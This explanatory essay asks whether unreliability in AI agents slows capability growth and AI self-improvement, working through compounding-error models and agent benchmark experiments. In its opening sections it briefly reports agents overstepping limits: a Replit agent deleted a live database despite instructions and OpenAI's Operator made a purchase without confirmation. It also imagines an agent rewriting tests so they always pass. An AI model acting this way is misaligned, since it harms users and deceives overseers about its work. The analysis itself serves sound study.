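# Does unreliability in AI agents slow capability growth and self-improvement?

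## What would it mean for unreliability to hold AI back?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent takes many steps towards a goal, such as repairing a fault in a program, with little or no human help. In each step, the model reads the record of what has happened so far and chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. Ordinary software then carries out the action and adds the result to the record. A short job may take five steps and a long one several hundred. Such agents are recent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, staff at that AI company copied short pieces of code out of chatbots from 2023 to 2025, whereas its agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

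Agents make mistakes, and when an agent works alone, nobody else is there to notice them. A wrong assumption at step 12 can spoil everything that depends on it at step 200. Some researchers think this limits how far agents can work alone, and therefore how far AI can speed up its own development. Others think it only delays this progress or makes it more expensive. The disagreement is hard to follow because "unreliable" covers several different failings and people draw different conclusions from unreliability.

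### Why a system that solves hard problems can fail at easy ones

In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every line, and *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Yet in 2025, AI agents failed to follow instructions that no competent office worker would find difficult. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and how OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without the user's confirmation.

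Training is part of the explanation. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and whatever earned a good score is strengthened. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check easily and automatically. A Lean proof is verifiable because the proof checker either accepts or rejects it, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Models have therefore improved fastest on tasks that are easy to grade, and how easy a task is to grade is only loosely related to how easy people find it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

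Failed attempts also do little harm when a task's results can be checked. If a model writes a thousand bad proofs and one good one, the checker discards the bad ones and the good one is still useful. But an agent with access to a database can delete it in a single bad attempt. A famous proof is therefore evidence about a model's best attempt, while someone who gives an agent access to company records depends on whichever attempt it happens to make. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that agents "feel like a cross between a genius and a 5 year old".

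### Reliability and the terms around it

An agent's capability is what it can do at all, while its reliability is how dependably it succeeds at a kind of task across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. An agent that cancels a customer's account when asked to "cancel my subscription" but not when asked to "end my plan" can do the task, but not reliably. Rabanser and colleagues treat the two as separate properties, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be highly reliable within its limits.

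Consistency, one part of reliability, means getting the same outcome when an agent repeats the same task. The essay *AI's Reliability Gap* illustrates its importance with an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time. Over four tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%, and the chance of four successes is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The first number matters to someone looking for a proof, who needs only one success, while the second matters to someone processing four customers' refunds, which must all be right.

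That calculation holds for one task with a fixed success rate, but not necessarily for an average over many tasks. An agent that always succeeded at four fifths of a benchmark's tasks and always failed at the rest would score 80%, and it would succeed four times in a row on 80% of the tasks, not 41%. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that the best model on a banking customer support benchmark succeeded in about 37% of single runs and succeeded four times in a row on about 21% of tasks. If every task had carried the same 37% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. Most of the model's successes therefore came from tasks it could do repeatedly. Its failures came mainly from tasks it could seldom do, with a smaller share from tasks on which it was erratic.

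Rabanser and colleagues build this distinction into their measure of consistency. They run each task several times, find the success rate p, compute (2p − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task the agent gets right half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score, and one it gets right 80% of the time scores 0.36. A task it always gets right scores 1, and so does one it always fails. A consistent agent can therefore still be a bad one, but its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

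Much of the debate uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that length (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The point where the curve crosses 50% is the 50% horizon. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which in early 2026 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take an engineer about five hours. The agent itself may need far less time than the engineer, or more.

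Self-correction means that a model finds and fixes its own mistake. It may use outside feedback, as when an agent runs a program's tests, sees one fail and fixes the line responsible, or it may find the error just by rereading its work. Self-correction matters because an agent that makes many small errors during a long task can still succeed if it catches and fixes them.

Recursive self-improvement is when AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. For example, a model might find a cheaper way to train its successor, which then finds a still cheaper way. People use the phrase for weaker and stronger versions of this process. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet". A company can speed up its research with agents long before that point, so evidence of faster research is not yet evidence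 of a fully autonomous process.

Alignment, finally, is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend. It is easy to confuse with reliability. An agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests every time so that anything passes. It would reliably get a passing score but be poorly aligned. In other cases, unreliability and misalignment are hard to tell apart from outside. For example, we can't tell from the deletion of Replit's database alone whether the agent lost track of its instructions or disregarded them. Rabanser and colleagues leave value alignment outside the scope of their study and use "safety" only for how much damage a failure does.

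### A ceiling, a delay or a cost

"Unreliability holds AI back" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Unreliability might hold AI back by limiting the length of task that agents can complete, however much developers improve them. Perhaps some minimum rate of error never goes away, so agents always fail if a task is long enough. In that case, time horizons might rise for years, but they should eventually flatten at every success rate. This would be the most serious form of the problem for recursive self-improvement, since designing a new model is a very long task and agents would need people to complete it.

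Flattening is hard to recognise because a benchmark can run out of difficult tasks before an agent reaches the limit of its ability. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes this range to the model having nearly exhausted the task set, with few very long tasks left to fail. METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reports that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. A flat stretch would support a ceiling only if the benchmark held enough sound tasks above it. A rising curve would still be compatible with a ceiling that lies further up, or one that applies to work requiring judgement but not to code.

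Unreliability may instead only delay AI. Agents would then become dependable on tasks of every length, but later than they first succeed occasionally. If so, horizons at high success rates should trail the 50% horizon but keep growing. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, or roughly two and a half doublings. If horizons double every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025, the 80% horizon runs about 17 months behind. If they double every four months, the pace in Newsroom America's account of METR's original plot, it runs about ten months behind.

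These conversions assume that both curves grow at the same rate, which anyone who believes in a ceiling would dispute. If the gap widened every year, the delay would keep lengthening. If the 80% curve stopped rising while the 50% curve continued, there would be a ceiling on the length of tasks agents can do reliably, even as they managed longer and longer tasks half the time. The lag also depends on the choice of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success the horizons forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times the one in OpenAI's data on its own internal work, and 41 times Google's. A lag of months on a benchmark could therefore be a lag of years in office work. The very high success rates that many users need are also hard to measure. If 2% of benchmark tasks are faulty, even a perfect agent will fail them, and nobody can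 use that benchmark to find a 99% horizon.

The remaining possibility is that agents finish the work, but checking, retries and human review use up part of the gain. Suppose one run of an agent costs $10 and a person's check of the result costs $30. If the check catches every failure and the agent starts again after each one, a finished task costs on average $40 divided by the success rate. That is $50 at 80% success, $80 at 50% and $160 at 25%. If a person could do the whole job for $100, the agent is worth using only when it succeeds more than 40% of the time. With an automatic check that costs almost nothing, a finished task costs about $40 even at 25% success. An unreliable agent can therefore be worth paying for in mathematics, where checking can be automated, but not in tax advice, where a person has to check the result.

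If the cost version is right, spending per finished task should rise as people give agents work that is longer and harder to check. That spending has to include reviewers' hours and be compared with what the same task would have cost without the agent, since longer tasks cost more whoever does them. Falling prices for running models could hide the effect for a time.

Some existing evidence is consistent with unreliability holding AI back. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% of the agents organisations were using took at most ten steps before a human intervened. It also cites Demirer, Yang and Musolff, who followed 100,000 software developers and found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Checking the agents' work may explain much of that difference, though weak demand for new products or slow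 approval within firms could also produce it. Automatic safeguards still leave work for people. *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, which reports a benchmark of six such safeguards by the technology publication InfoQ, found that self-correction and voting among several answers held back doubtful records without recovering accuracy. This replaced wrong answers with missing ones, which somebody still had to supply.

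Unreliability can impose a ceiling, a delay and a cost at the same time, on different kinds of work. A cost can also become something like a ceiling when completing a task costs more than the task is worth. That point varies between users, because an AI company that expects a better model in return may accept a bill that an accountancy firm would refuse.

The best-known participants in the debate do not fit neatly into these positions. Lambert expects friction to make self-improvement "lossy" and progress closer to linear than exponential. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, compares current agents to cars with defective brakes and wants the agents taken off the market until companies can fix them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of societal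 change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues.

On the other side, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, attributes most of the current speed-up to AI and thinks it could compound very quickly. If that is right, it is evidence against any ceiling low enough to have already stopped agents from helping with AI research. It is much weaker evidence against the other two claims, because a company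 can spend heavily on checks and retries, wait longer than it would like for dependable agents, and still move twice as fast as before.

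## How quickly do small errors add up over a long task?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ, so doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% and a 500-step task less than 1%.

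An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task when pⁿ = 0.5, where p is its chance of success at each step and n is the number of steps. Solving for n gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, which is about 69 steps at 99% per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows about ten times as many steps at the same 50% chance of success.

Pessimists and optimists both appeal to this formula. A pessimist can point out that an agent with an error rate of 1% per step, which would be excellent in an exam, will probably fail a task of a few hundred steps. To complete a 69-step task 99% of the time instead of half the time, an agent must cut its error rate from one in 100 steps to about one in 6,900.

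*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes the optimistic case that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it multiplies by ten the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error. Each doubling of that number, from 69 steps to 138 and then 276, requires the error rate to halve, from 1% to 0.5% and then 0.25%. The gain in accuracy therefore shrinks each time, and single-step scores would seem to level off while the length of feasible tasks grew exponentially. Flattening scores on short questions are thus poor evidence that agents have stopped improving at long tasks.

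The formula does not cover how hard it is to halve the error rate again. The halfway point grows exponentially with effort if every halving takes the same effort, but only in proportion to total effort if each halving takes twice as much as the one before. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how hard each further halving will be.

### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

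In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun, of New York University and at that time also Meta, used the formula to argue that "autoregressive" language models are doomed. Such models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) defined e as the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun wrote on his slide that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If e were 1%, half of all answers would be wrong after 69 tokens, or two to three sentences.

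In the online discussion *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a commenter called Razied gives a reason to expect this kind of trouble. A language model learns by imitating text that people wrote. Once it makes a mistake that no person would make, its input no longer resembles anything in its training, and its next predictions get worse. Razied's example is a model that annotates a chess game, writes that the queen has been captured when it has not, and continues as if it had. Razied also observes that halving the error rate "merely doubles" the length of coherent text, though Sinha and colleagues see the same fact as promising.

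Another commenter in that discussion objected that models often write a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer can then fall as the text gets longer, which the formula does not allow. A defender of LeCun replied with a different claim, that as a model's text gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable than typical human text of the same length. That may be true, but text unlike anything a person would have written can still be correct.

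The argument also depends on what counts as an error. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) states it formally for a task with exactly one correct response, so any departure from that response is a failure. Most tasks have many acceptable answers. LeCun's definition allows for this by counting only tokens after which no correct answer is possible, so a false sentence is not an error if the model can still retract it. This means that the e in LeCun's formula can't be measured simply by counting how often a model makes mistakes.

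*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that the independence of errors is a strong assumption. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions in the argument: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. Miranda accepts the algebra but asks whether models that work with an automatic checker meet these assumptions. In mathematics they do not. The proof checker Lean rejects faulty lines, so a model can replace them, and an early mistake need not ruin the rest of a long proof.

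LeCun has not changed his conclusion. In April 2026 he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The replies above do not address his other arguments, such as the claim that these models lack common sense and cannot plan. But his 2023 argument has failed as a prediction of how much correct text a model can write.

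### An agent's half-life

The same arithmetic returned in a more careful form when the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied it to whole tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by how many minutes a skilled person would need for it, as METR does. An agent's hazard rate is then its chance of making a fatal mistake in the next such minute, given that it has made none so far. Ord proposed that this rate is roughly constant throughout a task. If so, the agent's chance of success at a task of length t is

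S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. Agents would then have a half-life, like radioactive atoms. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

An advantage of this model is that it doesn't require a definition of a step. An hour-long task carries the same risk whether we treat it as one piece of work or as six ten-minute pieces. Ord suggested that the pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many subtasks, all of them necessary, and agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

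The model also predicts an agent's horizon at any success rate p. Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives

t = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it and the 99% horizon about 1/69. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the horizon by roughly ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon reaches it more than three and a half years after. Each extra nine adds almost two years to the delay, or just over one year if horizons double every four months. On these assumptions, unreliability only causes a delay, because a falling hazard rate lengthens all the horizons by the same proportion.

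Ord had compared the curve with METR's data by eye and called for a formal test. By February 2026 another researcher had carried one out, and Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new analysis used a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), which adds a parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1 and declines if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that an agent that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second. This would happen if the greatest risk were misunderstanding the task at the start.

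Compared with a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, a declining hazard means higher success rates on tasks longer than the horizon and lower success rates on shorter ones. The table shows what different curves imply for an agent with a 50% horizon (T₅₀) of five hours. METR uses the log-logistic curve, S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T₅₀)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls with task length. METR estimates β separately for each model, but the table uses 1 for simplicity.

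| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 75 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 99.9% | 26 seconds | 18 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The curves' horizon estimates differ by a factor of about two at 80% reliability and about seventeen at 99%. We cannot tell from existing data which curve is right. When METR (2026) tested many curves on tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well. METR also tried a version that caps success at 99.5%, since agents occasionally fail even very easy tasks. Under that cap, an agent cannot reach 99.9% reliability on any task, however short. Ord now calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". It would be better to measure reliability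 at that level on short tasks than to extrapolate it from a 50% horizon.

### Tasks of mixed difficulty

In a footnote to his 2025 paper, Ord had already noted that the curve could be flatter because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. So agents might not become less likely to fail as they work through a task.

If half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step, and half are hard, with a constant 2% chance, the average success rate falls to 50% at about 111 steps. A single constant hazard with the same 50% point would predict 93% success at 11 steps, 25% at 222 and 6% at 444, but the actual averages are 89%, 41% and 32%. The average is therefore worse on short tasks and better on long ones, as it would be if the hazard declined during each task. Here the pattern arises only because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks but still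 completes many of the long easy ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. Any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come equally well from tasks that each have a constant hazard or from tasks whose hazard rises. The Weibull estimates are ambiguous in the same way, because a fitted shape parameter of 0.6 shows only that the shape parameter within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of mixed difficulty, the Weibull fit gave 0.53, close to the figure Ord had found persuasive.

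Comparing an agent's success on two runs of a one-hour task with its success on one two-hour task of similar difficulty can help to separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both short runs succeed equals the chance that the long one does. If the hazard is lower in the second hour, the long run is more likely to succeed, because the two short runs go through the riskier first hour twice. If the hazard is higher in the second hour, it is more likely that both short runs succeed.

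Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no evidence of a declining hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising one. The evidence for a rise was weaker in the newer release. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten strongest models in that release showed a clear rise. The comparison also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are instead harder in kind, so that difficulty grows faster than human working time, the same data would appear even if the hazard did not rise as the agent worked. These results therefore do not establish either Ord's declining hazard or a rising one.

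### Errors that agents repair, survive or repeat

So far we have assumed that every error is fatal. Suppose an agent makes errors at a rate of e per step but catches and repairs a share c of them before they do harm. The chance of a fatal error per step is then e(1 − c), and the chance of success over n steps is (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. If e is 1% and c is 90%, the fatal error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690. Raising c from 90% to 95% doubles that length, as would halving the original error rate. An agent can therefore become much more reliable on long tasks by catching more of its errors, even if it makes just as many.

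An agent also has to spend steps fixing its errors. If errors occur in 1% of all its steps and each error takes 20 steps to fix, a fifth of its steps go to repairs. If each fix took 100 steps, the agent would make new errors as fast as it fixed old ones and never finish. Most fixes presumably take far fewer steps than that, but fixing a subtle mistake in the design of a large program might not.

In this formula some errors are still fatal, so success still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Miranda describes a process without fatal errors, in which an agent that goes off track always has some chance of recovering. If it goes off track at 1% of steps and has a 10% chance of recovering at each step after that, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long it works. In these models, success falls towards zero only if some mistakes are irreversible. An agent can correct a wrong line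 in a draft program, but it may not be able to restore a deleted database.

An outside check can have a similar effect even if the agent never notices its own mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 690-step task in about one attempt in a thousand. If someone checks only the finished result, the agent needs roughly 700,000 steps on average to succeed. If the task is divided into ten parts of 69 steps, with a reliable check after each, the agent needs about two attempts at each part, or 1,380 steps in total. This works only when partial results can be checked, which is true of a lemma in a proof but often not of the first month of a research project.

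Many errors do no harm. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) answer LeCun by separating the few key tokens that a text's meaning depends on from the rest, where a slip may be no worse than a clumsy synonym. They cite research in which about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant parts of the text. With a 1% error rate per token, a 1,000-token answer has a success rate of 0.004% if every error is fatal, but about 40% if only 90 of the tokens matter.

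This is a large difference, but if key tokens always make up 9% of a text, the decay is still exponential, only about eleven times slower. For the decay to be slower than exponential, the number of key decisions must grow more slowly than the text or stop growing. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical choices. That is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, but less so for a program in which every new component has to work. They have not measured how the number of key decisions grows, and they describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results.

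Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. If q is the error rate after a clean start and f is how strongly past errors raise it, the rate at step t is roughly q(1 + f)^(t−1). With q at 0.1% and f at 1%, the error rate at step 500 is about 14%, and the agent makes about 14 errors over those 500 steps, compared with an expected 0.5 if the rate stayed at 0.1%. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not fit it to data. Sinha and colleagues did observe this effect in models that answer immediately, but not in models that reason before answering.

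When one error leads to others, the original pⁿ doesn't change, because that formula assumes the first error ends the task. The effect matters for tasks that can still succeed after two or three mistakes but not after fourteen. Agents are more dependable than LeCun's formula suggests because tasks can tolerate some errors, but continuing after an error also gives it time to cause more, unless the agent repairs it or someone removes it from the agent's record.

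### What the formula can establish

Ududec's *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling* gives a version of the formula that holds for any agent, without assuming that steps are independent. The chance of completing a task is the product of the chances of doing each necessary step well enough, given that the agent has done all the earlier ones well enough. An agent that completes 1,000-step tasks 90% of the time must therefore average about one fatal, unrepaired error per 9,500 steps.

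The product of those chances doesn't show how they change over a task or from one generation of models to the next, so it can't establish that unreliability imposes a ceiling on progress. Any fixed rate of fatal errors limits how long an unchecked agent can work, but progress would hit a ceiling only if developers could never get that rate below some level, and no formula here includes such a level. The arithmetic also can't show that the problem will disappear, because that depends on whether error rates keep falling and whether agents repair the errors that remain.

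*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a review of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. Zhao proposes investigating this by running the same task at several lengths, repeating each run many times, and planting errors on purpose to see whether the agent recovers or makes more errors.

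## Do agents in experiments fail the way the arithmetic predicts?

Researchers can test the formula pⁿ by giving agents the same kind of work at several lengths. If every step carries the same risk, doubling a task's length should square the chance of completing it. A faster decline in success would mean that steps become riskier as the work goes on, or that long tasks are harder in some other way. If success declines more slowly, that would mean agents repair some of their mistakes, or the extra length adds little risk.

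Researchers can't easily make a task longer without also making it harder. They can come close by having the agent repeat one trivial operation, but few people need an agent for that. Longer versions of realistic tasks nearly always involve something new.

### Repeating one simple operation

To isolate the effect of length, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested seven open-weight models on 100 sequences each. All but the two smallest got the first addition right nearly every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns.

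A small constant error rate could produce that result, so the researchers also scored each addition separately, giving a model credit if it added correctly to a wrong total. Even on this measure, accuracy fell as the sequence went on, which contradicts the formula's assumption that p stays the same.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports a better fit. Nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, attempted four kinds of artificial task at lengths of 2 to 32 steps, for 10,664 runs in total. The tasks were simple: updating account balances, tracking a variable through a series of assignments, applying edits to a short string, and following a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. A geometric curve fitted the results better than either a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 pairings of model and task.

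But the best of three curves can still fit poorly, and some of Mittal's results don't fit a constant risk. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 links but only 13% at 16, where the formula predicts 76%. These percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but the drop is still too large to attribute to chance.

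Mittal also uses an average reliability of 61% per step to project success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but the formula gives about 2% and practically zero for the same lengths. Averaging over easy and hard tasks could produce numbers like Mittal's, but then no single rate per step would determine them.

### Lengthening realistic tasks

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON from more realistic work: using websites, running operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling a pair of simulated robot arms. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet three times at each length, for more than 3,100 runs in total.

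As tasks got longer, success usually held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions in website tasks, but later in operating-system and database work. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, then 26%, then 7%. If the first extension had only added another task as easy as the original, the rate would have fallen to about 86% instead of 41%.

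The design explains some of this steepness. The robot agent had to write its whole plan in advance, so it could not see that it had dropped a cube and try again. Joining tasks also created new ways to fail, as when an agent tried to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. For websites and operating systems, the researchers began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a preliminary run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, so scores might have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had not been made longer.

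The largest experiment, reported in *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), compared 396 different tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. It grouped them by how long a person would need, as short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to two hours) or very long (more than two hours). Ten open models attempted each task three times with each of two versions of the agent software, for 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler software, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

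Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. They treat a long task as four short ones, so a model that completes short tasks with probability p should complete long ones with probability p⁴. The table shows this test for all ten models.

| Model | Short tasks, observed | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81% | 78.8% |
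| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 78% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 43% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31% | 37.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 30% | 62.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, and GLM-4.5 Air missed by only about two points. Qwen3 30B fell well short, but its score on short tasks is uncertain by almost nine points either way, and that alone puts the prediction anywhere between 20% and 51%. The averages don't support the conclusion either. Raising the average short-task score of 76.3% to the fourth power gives about 34%, and averaging the ten separate predictions, a fairer comparison, gives 46%. Both are below the observed average of 50.5%. The evidence for a faster fall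 is stronger at medium length, if a medium task is equivalent to two short ones. On that assumption, six models did worse than predicted, most clearly Mistral Nemo, which scored 12% against a predicted 29%.

The result also depends heavily on how one measures length. In human working time, very long tasks are at least 24 times as long as short ones, so the formula would predict an average success rate of at most 9% on them, far below the observed 52.1%. But working time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks taking a person 45 to 60 minutes might need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

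For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent finished the first part of the task rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. The researchers cite this as further evidence that errors lead to more errors. But an agent that fails at the first part has had little time to accumulate mistakes, so a simpler explanation is that the very long tasks were harder from the start.

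Khanal and colleagues also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent begins to call tools in no apparent order. On very long tasks, they found meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but in no more than 4% of any other model's. Those two were among the three most successful models on those tasks. The researchers suggest that capable models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes lose control of them.

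The way they detected meltdowns may also have contributed to this finding. Their software flagged a run when the agent's recent tool calls became varied enough, which works out to four different tools in about five calls. A competent programmer might reach that threshold by reading a file, editing it, running the tests and searching the web for an error message, but an agent that called the same tool over and over would never reach it. The finding is therefore weak evidence that better models break down more often.

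### Losing the goal and going in circles

Success rates show how often agents fail but not what goes wrong. In HORIZON, an agent working with a file of integers added them up and displayed the file, then for no apparent reason counted the files in a system directory and gave that number, 54, as its final answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues also describe a shopping agent that filtered for new products and, many pages later, put a refurbished one in the basket. The instruction to buy new was still in the agent's context (the text the model receives as input at each step) but no longer affected its choice.

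*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews a study in which web agents succeeded at 40% to 50% of short tasks. When the experimenters placed the same tasks inside a longer history, success fell below 10%, mainly because agents lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. The original request was still in the context, but a model has to pick out what matters from everything there, and the request becomes a smaller part of that text with every page the agent opens.

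A loop can start with a very minor mistake. Another HORIZON agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the figure, $365.42, but decided to visit the video games page before reporting it. It then went back and forth between that page and the orders, finding the figure again each time, until it reached the limit of 60 steps. It did nothing irreversible and could have answered correctly at almost any point. The formula doesn't account for agents that run out of steps without making a fatal error.

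Agents can also wait indefinitely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking for Turner in the company chat, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

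### Errors that stay in the context

A mistake can remain in an agent's context long after the agent makes it. To test whether this causes further mistakes, Sinha and colleagues wrote made-up histories for their running-total task. They varied the share of wrong answers in the earlier turns and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were the same length, so length could not explain any difference in accuracy.

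The models became less accurate as the history contained more errors. Large open models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained wrong answers that appeared to be their own. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. A larger model may be better at picking up that pattern, which would explain why size did not help.

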